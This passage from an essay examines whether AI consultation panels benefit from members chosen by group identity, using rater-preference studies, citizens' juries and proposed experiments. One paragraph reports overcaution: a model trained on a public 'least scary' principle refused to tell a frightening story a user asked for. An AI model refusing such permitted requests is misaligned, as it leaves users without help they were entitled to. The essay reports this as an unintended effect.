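A sceptic could reply that even these questions only seem new. People who care about free speech already have a reason to object when a chatbot refuses to write a satire. Those who value personal autonomy can say that adults should get the medical information they ask for. Many religious people believe that only humans have souls, and they may be able to decide without a panel whether a chatbot deserves moral consideration. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, similarly thinks that AI creates no new division in party politics for most voters, because they add dislike of it to the attitudes their side already holds.

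The evidence on slant and on the British government's use of AI supports the view that questions about AI values follow existing political divisions. When a new question closely resembles an old one, people can apply the answer they already have, and experience with chatbots adds little. For example, a panel on whether police should use AI to identify protesters would find many of its arguments in earlier disputes over surveillance.

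But an old value can support opposite answers to a new question. When a chatbot refuses to write a satire about a religious leader, the user may see an attack on free speech, while the company can say that free speech includes deciding what its own product writes. Similarly, if a man with a gambling habit tells a chatbot on Monday never to help him bet, and on Saturday orders it to forget what he said, respecting his autonomy could mean obeying either instruction. A recovering gambler on the panel may know which one he would later be glad the chatbot had followed, which she could not learn from her party's view of personal freedom. Her experience is useful here because people agree on the value but have not yet worked out what it requires.

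Any single question could stop being unformed quickly. The complaint about slant went from a set of embarrassing pictures to a presidential order in less than a year and a half, and opposition to data centres jumped in four months. One widely reported death or one speech by a presidential candidate could do the same for companion chatbots. But companies keep adding abilities to their models, and each can raise questions that users have never faced. Questions about the treatment of users will therefore probably remain unformed for longer than questions about regulation, even as particular disputes settle. A panel might begin work on a question that nobody in politics has noticed, and the parties might take sides before it reports.

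## How well does group membership predict what people want from AI?

A recovering gambler on an AI panel can speak for other gamblers only if her judgment helps predict theirs. This matters most when their interests are unformed and she must rely on her own reactions. In the earlier example of ten issues, shared background was a poor cue when it predicted only 55 per cent of a voter's views. Researchers have measured how well background predicts people's ratings of AI models, mostly using age, sex, race, education and politics.

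### How far one member can stand in for another

How well group membership predicts people's answers is usually measured by the share of variance that lies between groups. Variance is the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall average. Part of it comes from differences between the groups' averages, and the rest from differences among members of the same group. At 0 per cent, knowing someone's group does not improve a guess about her answer, and at 100 per cent, everyone in a group gives the same answer.

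Suppose two groups are equally large and equally varied, and their averages differ by *d* standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of members from their own group's average). Each group's average is then *d*/2 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is *d*²/4. The variance within groups is 1, so the share of the total variance that lies between groups is *d*²/(*d*² + 4).

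For example, users might score from 1 to 10 how blunt they want a chatbot to be. If younger users average 6.5 and older users 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the gap is half a standard deviation and accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in scores (0.25/4.25).

The last column of the table shows what this means for a panel. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen user's score is closer to that of a random person from her own age group than to that of a random person from the other group, assuming scores in each group follow a bell curve.

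| Gap between averages (standard deviations) | Variance between groups (%) | Own-group member is the closer match (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 52 |
| 1 | 20 | 58 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |

A survey of 100 people from each group would usually detect a gap of half a standard deviation between the groups' averages. With a gap that size, a single older panel member would have only a 52 per cent chance of being a better stand-in for an older user than a younger member would be. The survey can detect the gap because it averages out differences among individuals, but one panel member's views may be far from her group's average.

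### Ratings of texts and conversations

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten collections of ratings, including judgments of whether tweets were toxic or emails polite. The raters' recorded traits together accounted for between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Traits of the same kinds accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012, though that figure includes political attitudes as well as demographics.

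These shares understate how well background predicts disagreement, because much of the variance comes from differences between the texts. Almost everyone rates a threat as more toxic than a recipe, for example. Hu and Collier's figures imply that background explains roughly 1 to 15 per cent of the variance among people who rate the same text. If membership in one of two equal-sized groups explained 15 per cent, a random member of a person's own group would match their rating more closely than a random member of the other group about 56 per cent of the time.

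Some of the remaining variance is noise, since people do not always give the same rating twice. Hu and Collier suggest that some also comes from personality, moral beliefs and lived experience, which the collections seldom record. This fits Xydias's complaint that researchers infer experience from group membership instead of asking about it.

Guessing an individual's view from her group's average is an ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found that adding raters' group traits to a statistical model did not significantly improve its predictions of each rater's ratings of toxic content. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, repeated the test with a language model and five collections of ratings by 2,614 people. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions if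 it had already trained on her other ratings, but giving it an identification number for her improved them much more. Neither helped with raters whose ratings the model had not trained on.

The traits helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits was unique, so they served as another way to identify individual raters. But only one of the five collections concerned conversations with AI, and its 104 raters were too few for a model to learn much about how, say, older Hispanic women differ from everyone else.

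Background may matter more on some subjects than others. Orlikowski and colleagues note that differences seem strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic content. Mansbridge's rule about left-handers predicts this. An average over thousands of tweets and emails would largely hide such an effect, because most of them aren't about any particular group.

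In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared how well people's demographic traits and their earlier ratings predict their other ratings. Demographic traits generally added little, except in a survey of US political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Earlier ratings helped significantly in all four of the large collections they studied. A company could probably learn more about a candidate for its panel by asking her to rate a dozen sample replies than by asking her age and race. But it would then be selecting her for her opinions, as in Phillips's politics of ideas, and only on questions it had already thought to ask.

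### Preferences among chatbots

Several larger projects asked people to compare replies from AI models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Those models are long out of date, but the project is still unusual in linking each rating to a detailed profile of the rater.

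Model rankings varied with where people came from. One model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and another fell seven places among those from Asia. Random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so chance may explain part of these shifts. Individual preferences differed even among people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked.

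Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, their choice suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as a representative group's choice did, but it suited people who were not white less well. Small differences between groups can therefore affect a collective choice, even though they are little help in predicting what any one person wants. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when participants saw it beside three others, so no choice could have pleased everyone.

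Preferences among models varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics in a much larger study. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models by talking with them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One French model ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

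Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, though, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places. The age gap still suggests that a panel balanced by race and party could be unrepresentative if its members were all about the same age. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and also found that age, gender and education mattered, but that their effects varied with the kind of AI and the setting.

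Nationality can also hide a wide range of values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study for Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four replies to everyday requests, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. The prepared replies differed in whether they leaned towards religion and tradition or secular reasoning, and in whether they stressed security or self-expression.

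In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned in each direction. A panel member from India or France could therefore want either a secular or a religious reply. The 21 AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested were far more uniform. Almost all their replies in English were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. A company that wanted a representative for the users its model serves badly might do better to look for someone with traditional values than someone of a particular nationality.

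The same team released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers could use the dataset to calculate how much of the disagreement over a chatbot's reply is between groups.

OpenAI ran a smaller exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts, and an AI model ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's model specification. People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

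The other 20 per cent could arise because everyone disagrees with the specification occasionally or because one group disagrees with it constantly. Only the second would be a reason to give that group a descriptive representative. OpenAI left the analysis of disagreement among the participants for later research.

### Reweighting the raters

If groups differ little on average, reweighting them should change an AI model little. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a company's raters but 20 per cent of the population, and its average score is half a standard deviation above everyone else's. Weighting the group by its share of the population raises the overall average by only 0.05 of a standard deviation (0.1 × 0.5).

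Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried such a correction on real models. They used 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 PRISM raters to train copies of Llama, an open model from Meta, in four ways:

- The unweighted copy learned from all the comparisons as they stood.
- The reweighted copy used the same comparisons, but each rater counted in proportion to her chance of winning a place in a lottery. The lottery filled panels of 145 people who matched US adults on seven traits, including ethnicity, religion, education and age.
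- The single-panel copy learned only from the members of one panel drawn in that lottery.
- The US-sample copy learned from 230 raters in PRISM's own representative sample of Americans.

Another AI model then ranked the copies' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles. About 1,000 US adults had helped write these principles for Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

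The reweighted copy beat the unweighted one 52.0 per cent of the time (±1.4 points), where chance would give 50. The single-panel copy beat the unweighted one 61.8 per cent of the time. The copies ranked in the same order in two smaller versions of Llama, and the advantage of reweighting grew with model size.

The higher figure is weaker evidence for choosing raters by background than it appears, because the extra ten points probably have a cause other than matching the population. Sana and colleagues prove that training on a panel from the lottery has, averaged over all possible draws, the same objective as training on the reweighted comparisons, so matching the population should help both copies about equally.

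The single-panel copy may have come first by luck, because the researchers drew only one panel. Repetition may also have helped. The copy had a tenth of the unweighted copy's data but the same number of training steps, so it trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened its training, it still came first, by a slightly smaller margin.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States, yet the single-panel copy beat the US-sample copy 57.6 per cent of the time at following principles that Americans had chosen. Sana and colleagues suggest that their lottery better covered people with rare combinations of traits. They could test this by drawing twenty panels and checking whether most of them performed as well.

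The reweighted copy provides the cleaner comparison because it learned from the same people as the unweighted one. Its two-point advantage is what one would expect if the groups differed only modestly. That advantage also depends on an AI judge's ratings of how well answers fit written principles. Nobody asked members of the groups given more weight whether they preferred the new model.

### Noticing what others overlook

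A defender of descriptive seats can accept these figures and object that they measure the wrong thing. Carol Moseley-Braun was valuable to the Senate because she noticed a Confederate flag in a routine patent renewal, though her average rating of a hundred ordinary bills might have been close to her colleagues'. As Mansbridge says of left-handers, an insight needs to be stated only once, so a panel can benefit from it even if most members of the group would have missed it too.

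Suppose a draft rule for a chatbot has a flaw that 20 per cent of former prisoners would spot, but only 1 per cent of other people. In a survey with equal numbers of both, group membership would account for less than 10 per cent of the variance in who spotted it. But if a panel of 12 people read the draft independently, the chance that at least one of them spots the flaw is 53 per cent when three are former prisoners and 11 per cent when none are. Group membership can therefore make a large difference to what a panel finds even when it is a poor predictor of what each person will say.

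Ratings of preset prompts cannot detect this advantage, because the researchers have already decided what people will judge. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to offering someone an apple or a banana when she wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. In one of their examples, a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. If every reply on offer is secular, her ratings cannot show that she wanted one that drew on her faith. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback it received.

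Letting people choose their own topics solves only part of the problem, because someone who asks for a recipe seldom learns how a chatbot would treat a suicidal user. In the conversations that Petrova and colleagues collected, participants called 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety a tie, but only 10 per cent of comparisons on overall quality.

Background seems to affect what people bring up. In PRISM, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people raised elections more often than younger people. Kirk and colleagues tested links between topics and personal traits, and about 11 per cent passed a threshold that about 1 per cent would pass by chance. But people of many backgrounds raised each topic, and choosing a subject for conversation is very different from finding a flaw in a rule.

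Other evidence suggests that overlooked preferences can come to light without a representative from the group. When Zhang and colleagues asked an AI model for four replies that represented diverse values, without naming any, the proportion of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent. At OpenAI, a researcher who read participants' explanations inferred that they would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which an automated analysis of the same material had missed. The researcher needed the participants' own words to infer this, but did not need to share their background.

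The claim about noticing therefore needs separate evidence. Otherwise its defenders could dismiss any result from rating studies, however small the differences between groups.

Before adopting a new set of rules, a company could test whether panels that include former prisoners notice problems that other panels miss. It would give the same draft to many panels of 12 and ask an open question about what could go wrong. Three places on each panel would go to former prisoners in half the panels, chosen at random, and to members of the public drawn by lottery in the other half. Members would write down the problems they saw before talking to one another, so the company could tell who had noticed each one. Each panel's final report would show which problems it still considered worth raising after discussion. Reviewers who did not know where a problem came from would judge whether it was real and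 serious.

If the difference were as large as in the example, 53 per cent against 11, the company would need about 20 panels of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. If it were 50 per cent against 30, the company would need more than 90 of each for the same chance. It could add panels that had no former prisoners but had read a briefing by a prisoners' organisation, to test whether a briefing could substitute for a former prisoner on the panel. Before any panel met, the company's staff would have to write down every problem they already expected, because an objection often looks obvious once someone has made it.

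## Have citizens' juries and councils on AI raised concerns that nobody had anticipated?

An organiser needs a record of what everyone expected before a jury met to know whether the jury noticed something new. Few organisers of consultations on AI seem to have kept such a record. The best substitutes are the briefings they gave to members and the rules that developers had already published.

By this standard, a jury has raised a new concern only if neither the organisers' briefing nor earlier lists by experts and developers included it, and a member drew it from experience. Suppose a jury is reviewing a chatbot that helps people find work. A former prisoner points out that it tells every user to apply online, although some people leave prison under conditions that bar them from the internet. If the briefing described such conditions, the jury has only repeated the briefing. If a lawyer on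 the jury had read about them, the jury could have found the problem without a former prisoner.

The former prisoner might have written the same warning on a form at home, without any discussion, or he might have thought of it only after another member described using a chatbot to look for a job.

A panel's contribution also depends on who already knew about the concern. If most former prisoners knew about the problem but no developer did, the panel has fixed a failure of communication. If nobody had made the connection before the meeting, the panel has helped to articulate an uncrystallized interest.

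### The 2019 juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this made them less accurate. Each jury met for five days (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants and matched them to the English population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They excluded anyone with expertise or a special interest in the subject. This rule keeps out lobbyists, but read strictly, it could also exclude someone a hiring program had repeatedly rejected.

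Jurors heard witnesses, discussed three imaginary systems in small groups, and voted on which one organisations should use in each of four situations.

| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than experts (votes) | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts (votes) | No explanation, more accurate than experts (votes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
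| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Many professionals had assumed that patients would insist on explanations, so the jurors' votes on medicine were a surprise. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself, though those physicians were not asked to give up accuracy for it. But the organisers had written both explanation and accuracy into the jurors' question, so the jurors ranked known concerns without adding a new one.

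The jurors' reasons come closer to meeting the test. Several wanted job applicants to receive explanations so that they could do better next time. A juror in Coventry noticed that the kidney system would learn mainly from patients well enough to have had a transplant, and so might serve sicker patients badly. This is a good point, but the study doesn't link it to the juror's own life.

It might have come from a witness. A patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, a charity, both testified. The witnesses on jobs and crime were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems rather than be subject to their decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the votes.

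It is also hard to say how much the five days of discussion mattered. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, survey participants also put accuracy first, without any deliberation, after reading short definitions and using a slider to trade accuracy against explanation.

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions. In the stroke case, 31 jurors later voted for the unexplained system, so at least 18 of those 23 must have voted for it. They may have changed their minds, or disliked automation in general but accepted it for strokes.

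The juries influenced policy. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had helped to pay for them and drew on the results in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions.

The People's Panel on AI, held in Britain in November 2023, gave its members more freedom. *Connected by Data's Involving the public in AI policymaking* presents it as a model for panels that observe debates about AI, question the participants and publish a review. Members of such a panel can point out what experts have left out, which is harder for jurors who must choose between three systems. Connected by Data concludes that the method was feasible and useful, but this doesn't show that the panel raised concerns the experts had missed.

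### Rules from a thousand Americans

The 75 principles that Sana and colleagues used to rank their models came from a much larger exercise. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after voting on 30. They could not reply to one another, so the exercise is better evidence about collecting ideas than about discussing them.

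The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company could not track race, so the researchers could not check whether Black or Hispanic Americans took part in proportion to their numbers. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this rule had attracted more spam. The rule excluded people who knew little about the technology but whose employers or landlords might be using it.

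Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of reporting anything. A warning about a problem that the technology cannot yet cause may seem irrelevant for the same reason.

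About half of the concepts in the finished constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was already using for Claude. The best candidate for a new concern is a principle that favours replies "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". The researchers wrote it by combining three statements. Disability did not appear in Anthropic's constitution or in the 21 example statements the organisers wrote to start the voting.

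However, software designers outside Anthropic had worked on accessibility for decades, so experts had anticipated the general concern. The study also doesn't link any of the three statements to a disabled participant. A participant without a disability could have written them after watching a parent struggle with a website, or out of a sense of fairness.

The researchers trained an experimental model on the public's principles and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. But the test measures stereotyping, so it cannot show whether a blind user would find the model's replies easier to use.

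Participants also failed to anticipate some effects of their own rules. One principle favored the "least scary" response, and the model then refused to tell a frightening story to a user who wanted one. The public's constitution also had no close match for Anthropic's principles on content suitable for children and on giving an impression of medical authority, although participants had been able to vote on an example statement about medical and legal advice.

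The researchers' method of choosing statements makes it hard for an unfamiliar concern to be selected. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other, and kept the statement if the result was at least 0.723. This is equivalent to agreement from roughly 85 per cent of each group (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72).

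If disabled people make up 10 per cent of both groups and all of them support a statement, it still needs the support of about 83 per cent of everyone else, and "unsure" answers count against it as much as disagreement. The method stops a large opinion group from overruling a smaller one, but it doesn't protect people who are a minority in both. A general appeal for accessibility can pass because almost nobody objects to it. But a more specific rule, on how a chatbot should describe a photograph to a blind user, might fail because most participants don't know whether it is right.

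In *vTaiwan's Recursive Public*, a 2023 online deliberation, at least 70 per cent of participants agreed on 307 of the 389 statements in a worldwide exercise on priorities for AI. They reached that level on only 2 of the 51 statements that a group of young people had written about regional and cultural differences, so an organiser who kept only statements with 70 per cent support would have discarded the other 49. The subject may explain the gap better than the writers' age.

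Organisers looking for new concerns therefore have reason to keep disputed statements too. Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has commissioned "Alignment Assemblies" on generative AI, partly to identify the critical debates. The assemblies combine data from Polis with meetings of professionals and the public.

### Consultations within particular groups

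In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind instead consulted one group at a time. They held eight online discussions with 44 Americans, who took part as women, Latinos, African Americans or Southeast Asians. Each group had two sessions, with different participants in each.

The design comes close to testing for unanticipated concerns. Specialists in hate speech first listed harmful themes for each group. The researchers used these themes to generate conversations between a user and a chatbot, and chose ambiguous ones for participants to judge. In each group's first session, the moderator asked what the themes had missed, "based on your experience". The researchers then used the answers to help prepare the second session. However, the published comparison does not separate the concerns that participants added from their reactions to the specialists' themes.

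Bergman and colleagues turned the discussions into 38 rules and compared these with the developers' rules for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the five categories that best illustrate the differences. Some rules belong to more than one category, so the figures are shares of all category labels.

| Category | STELA (%) | Claude (%) | Sparrow (%) | Llama 2 (%) |
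| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Helpful | 19 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Humble | 13 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Factual | 11 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Harmless | 11 | 30 | 38 | 73 |

The participants put much more weight on impartiality than the developers did. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people may care especially about careful, impartial answers if others have often dismissed what they know. But the general sample in *Collective Constitutional AI* also stressed objectivity and impartiality much more than Anthropic had. So the developers may have underrated something most Americans wanted, in which case a company could have learned it from a survey.

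Even some rules that came from only one group, which might seem better evidence of shared experience, had been at least partly anticipated. Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", but the specialists had already listed the portrayal of Latinos as "illegals". African American participants said that a chatbot should not infer race from skin colour, which is more specific than anything in the developers' rules, though the rules for Claude and Sparrow already discouraged unsupported assumptions about users.

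The participants' explanations contain more than the finished rules. In one conversation, a chatbot said that few African Americans worked in technology because they had less access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct, but said state authorities "don't provide the same services to black schools." In another, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that after five years in the industry he no longer counted as underprivileged. Participants worried that such a hasty answer could put someone off higher education.

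Under the researchers' rules, a chatbot should provide context and avoid assumptions. A developer who read only the rules would not learn about the schools or the scholarship, and much of what the participants knew would therefore not reach the model.

Bergman and colleagues did not show the same conversations to a mixed group, so it is difficult to tell how much the participants' backgrounds contributed. A white teacher might have made the same objection about schools. The four groups also discussed different examples, so differences between their rules may reflect those examples.

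The choice of material influenced what people brought up. The rules for Claude covered dangers to humanity's survival. None of the STELA groups mentioned these dangers, but the researchers had shown them conversations about stereotypes and insults. The same problem affects any comparison with *Collective Constitutional AI*, because people who read a particular conversation will probably give more specific answers than people who write general rules, whatever their background.

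For *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) held discussions with 56 disabled people in 19 small groups, in which participants talked to a chatbot. Each conversation began with a request for a story, such as one about a disabled person doing their job, and participants then chose their own follow-up questions. This gave them more freedom than people have when they rate preset replies.

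They rarely called the replies offensive or toxic, but they objected to subtler stereotypes, such as stories in which an able-bodied person rescues a disabled person. They also recognised "inspiration porn", which presents disabled people's ordinary lives as uplifting for others. A developer who asked only whether a reply was toxic, hateful or insulting would have missed most of these problems.

Even so, the researchers had already seen signs of the problem. In a pilot, nine of their colleagues labelled replies as stereotypes more often than as toxic or hateful, and the researchers added a question about stereotypes before the main study. The disabled participants explained more precisely which stereotypes the chatbot repeated and why they were harmful.

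The participants also already knew the stereotypes from their own lives and from the media. Disabled people could have described the problem earlier if developers had asked them, so the discussions support Mansbridge's argument about communication better than her argument about unformed interests.

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports a similar result for AI-generated images. In eight groups, 25 disabled people found that models kept producing the same reductive picture of each disability. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that AI systems rated hostile comments about disability as less toxic than disabled people did. A company that relied on automated ratings would therefore underestimate how toxic disabled people find these comments. Because the study compared disabled people with software, it cannot show whether non-disabled panel members would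 underestimate this too.

Researchers can leave still more room for unexpected answers by starting with what people do every day. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with a variety of disabilities how trust, privacy and identity affected their use of generative AI. The title suggests that people may keep using a tool they distrust, a concern that counting users would miss.

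None of this changes a model unless developers act on it. Bergman and colleagues leave open whether their rules would reduce harm better than the developers' own. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), researchers worked with community members and specialists to collect data and decide how to judge health chatbots. This is a more practical use of consultation than a list of recommendations, which may go unread, because developers can run the resulting tests on each new model.

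### The assemblies of 2025 and 2026

Public consultation on AI has become common. In July 2026 a group of universities and charities launched the PAVE Case Book, a collection of more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the previous five years. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the projects involved over 200,000 people from more than 95 countries. That averages about 2,500 people per project, and a citizens' jury usually has a few dozen members at most, so large consultations must account for most of the participants.

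Having many participants does not ensure that the right people take part. Susan Oman, one of the researchers behind the collection, had argued earlier that the evidence used in AI governance did not adequately represent the people whom AI harms most.

The Case Book provides evidence for *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a report by Davies and three co-authors. They argue that public participation gives decisions legitimacy, makes them harder for special interests to capture, and gives affected communities direct influence over the rules. An assembly could do all of this without telling experts anything new. For example, its members might endorse a well-known safeguard and make it easier for a government to adopt.

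Interest in assemblies was still growing in the autumn of 2026. Part of their appeal, as Frazier (2026) explains in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, is that polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge different proposals. In September, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Such a toolkit could include a request for organisers to publish the problems they expect before an assembly meets and to record how each new concern arose, so that even small assemblies would add to the evidence on whether assemblies raise unanticipated concerns.

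Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned their own deliberative projects, and Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* examines the projects' purpose, design and outcomes. A company that commissions a project can choose its question, and participants may have little chance to say that it is the wrong one.

The reported results are often about participants' opinions on the question they were asked. Meta's Community Forum used an online platform from Stanford University that led to changes of opinion and greater trust in democratic processes, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A change of opinion shows that deliberation affected participants, but an argument in the briefing could have caused it, rather than a new concern that participants raised.

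OpenAI's finding about indirect signs of suicidal intent comes closer to being a new concern. But participants wrote their comments individually, so the finding did not come from discussion, and specialists in suicide prevention already knew about such signs.

### Separating membership from discussion

None of these consultations clearly produced a concern that meets all three parts of the test. The principle on disability came from people whose experience nobody recorded, and the specific objections in STELA and the disability groups were mostly about problems that members of those groups already knew. This is reasonable evidence that talking to affected people improves a developer's knowledge, but weak evidence that those people discover interests nobody had yet put into words. It also does not show that affected people need seats on a mixed panel to contribute.

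The organisers were mostly trying to answer other questions, so the lack of clear cases does not show that such discoveries are rare. A company could learn more from the experiment described earlier, in which some panels include former prisoners and others do not, if it also varied whether members talked to one another. Half the panels of each kind would discuss the draft rules. In the other half, members would work alone and the company would pool their answers. The table uses invented results to show the average number of valid new concerns per panel.

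| | Members work alone | Members discuss the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No former prisoners | 2 | 3 |
| Three former prisoners | 4 | 7 |

Including former prisoners adds two concerns when members work alone, and discussion adds one when there are no former prisoners. If these effects added up, panels with both former prisoners and discussion would find five concerns. They find seven, so the extra two depend on former prisoners and other members talking to each other. Mansbridge's account predicts such a gain, because people develop unfamiliar ideas better together. If other members dismissed what the former prisoners said, these panels could instead find fewer than five.

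The company could add panels of only former prisoners, as in STELA. They might speak more freely there, but nobody from outside the group would be present to ask about things they take for granted.

The 2019 juries show why one panel of each kind would not be enough. Organisers recruited both juries the same way, and both heard the same evidence from the same witnesses. Yet 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the system with partial explanations for job applicants, compared with 6 of 18 in Manchester. If one jury had reserved places for unemployed people, an observer might easily have attributed the difference to those places.

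The list of expected problems also needs to be thorough, because remarks about problems missing from it could wrongly look original. The company could combine its staff's predictions with published rules and outside experts' lists, and ask several AI models to criticise the draft. Members who raised something new would then explain privately how they had thought of it, because a problem that a former prisoner had read about in a newspaper, for example, would not be evidence for the value of experience.

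Such an experiment would not be very expensive for a large AI company. Bergman and colleagues paid each participant $150. At that rate, paying the participants in 20 panels of 12 for each of the four combinations would cost $144,000, not including recruiters, moderators and staff. Eighty panels might be enough to detect a large effect of membership, but the company would probably need many more to tell whether former prisoners contribute more when they can talk to the others.

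## What does choosing members by group identity cost in competence and accountability?

Even if former prisoners find problems that other members of an AI panel would miss, reserving places for them might lead the company to pass over abler people and appoint members who answer to nobody outside it. Pennock expresses the worry about ability in his remark about morons, and Mansbridge replies that this worry comes mostly from confusing microcosmic selection with selective descriptive representation.

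She accepts much of it for a legislature chosen by lot. Many people who run for office have spent years learning the work, and voters then choose among them. She thinks, from her study of a New England town meeting, that a random sample of Americans could show leadership and initiative, and she is not sure it would be "incapacitatingly worse" than the present Congress. But she concludes that national lawmaking takes so much skill that the loss would outweigh the benefits.

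A descriptive seat only adds one requirement to the existing ones. Mansbridge grants that any extra requirement, such as five years' residence in a district, weakens the others a little. She expects the loss of talent to be "almost infinitesimally small" on two conditions: many people have the trait, and the group's low numbers among representatives are unrelated to its members' ability to represent others. A seat for people who have never used a chatbot would fail the second condition, because the inexperience that keeps them off AI panels would also make it harder for them to judge a chatbot's rules.

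The loss in competence is also larger when fewer members of the group apply. Suppose 100 people apply for one place on a panel, their ability follows a bell curve, and the company picks the ablest. On average, the person chosen will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the typical applicant. If the place must go to a woman and 50 of the applicants are women, the figure falls only to about 2.25. If it must go to a former prisoner and ten have applied, the figure falls to about 1.5.

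The company could recover most of that loss by persuading 50 former prisoners to apply. Mansbridge suggests similar remedies for legislatures, such as higher salaries and public funding for campaigns. She believes low pay and fund-raising already drive away far more talented people than attention to ethnicity and gender would.

The calculation also leaves out the purpose of the seat. If the panel needs to know how prisoners would react to a rule, knowledge of prison is part of the ability the company is looking for. It also assumes that whoever makes the appointment wants the most capable person, which is not always true in politics.

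### A quota for Swedish councillors

In 1993, after a network of women threatened to found a rival party, Sweden's Social Democratic Party ordered its local branches to alternate men and women on their candidate lists. *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke and colleagues, 2017) uses this order to test whether a quota lowers the competence of politicians.

The researchers measured politicians' competence by comparing their incomes with those of people of the same sex and of similar age, education, industry and municipality. Politicians counted as competent if they did better on this comparison than the median elected politician in their party. The researchers left out the years during and after a full-time political post so that political salaries would not distort the result.

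Politicians who were competent by this measure were about 9 percentage points more likely to win re-election. Among men who had taken the tests for military service, those the researchers classed as competent scored 0.08 standard deviations higher on cognitive ability and 0.15 higher on leadership. These differences are small, so the measure is more useful for comparing large groups than for judging one councillor.

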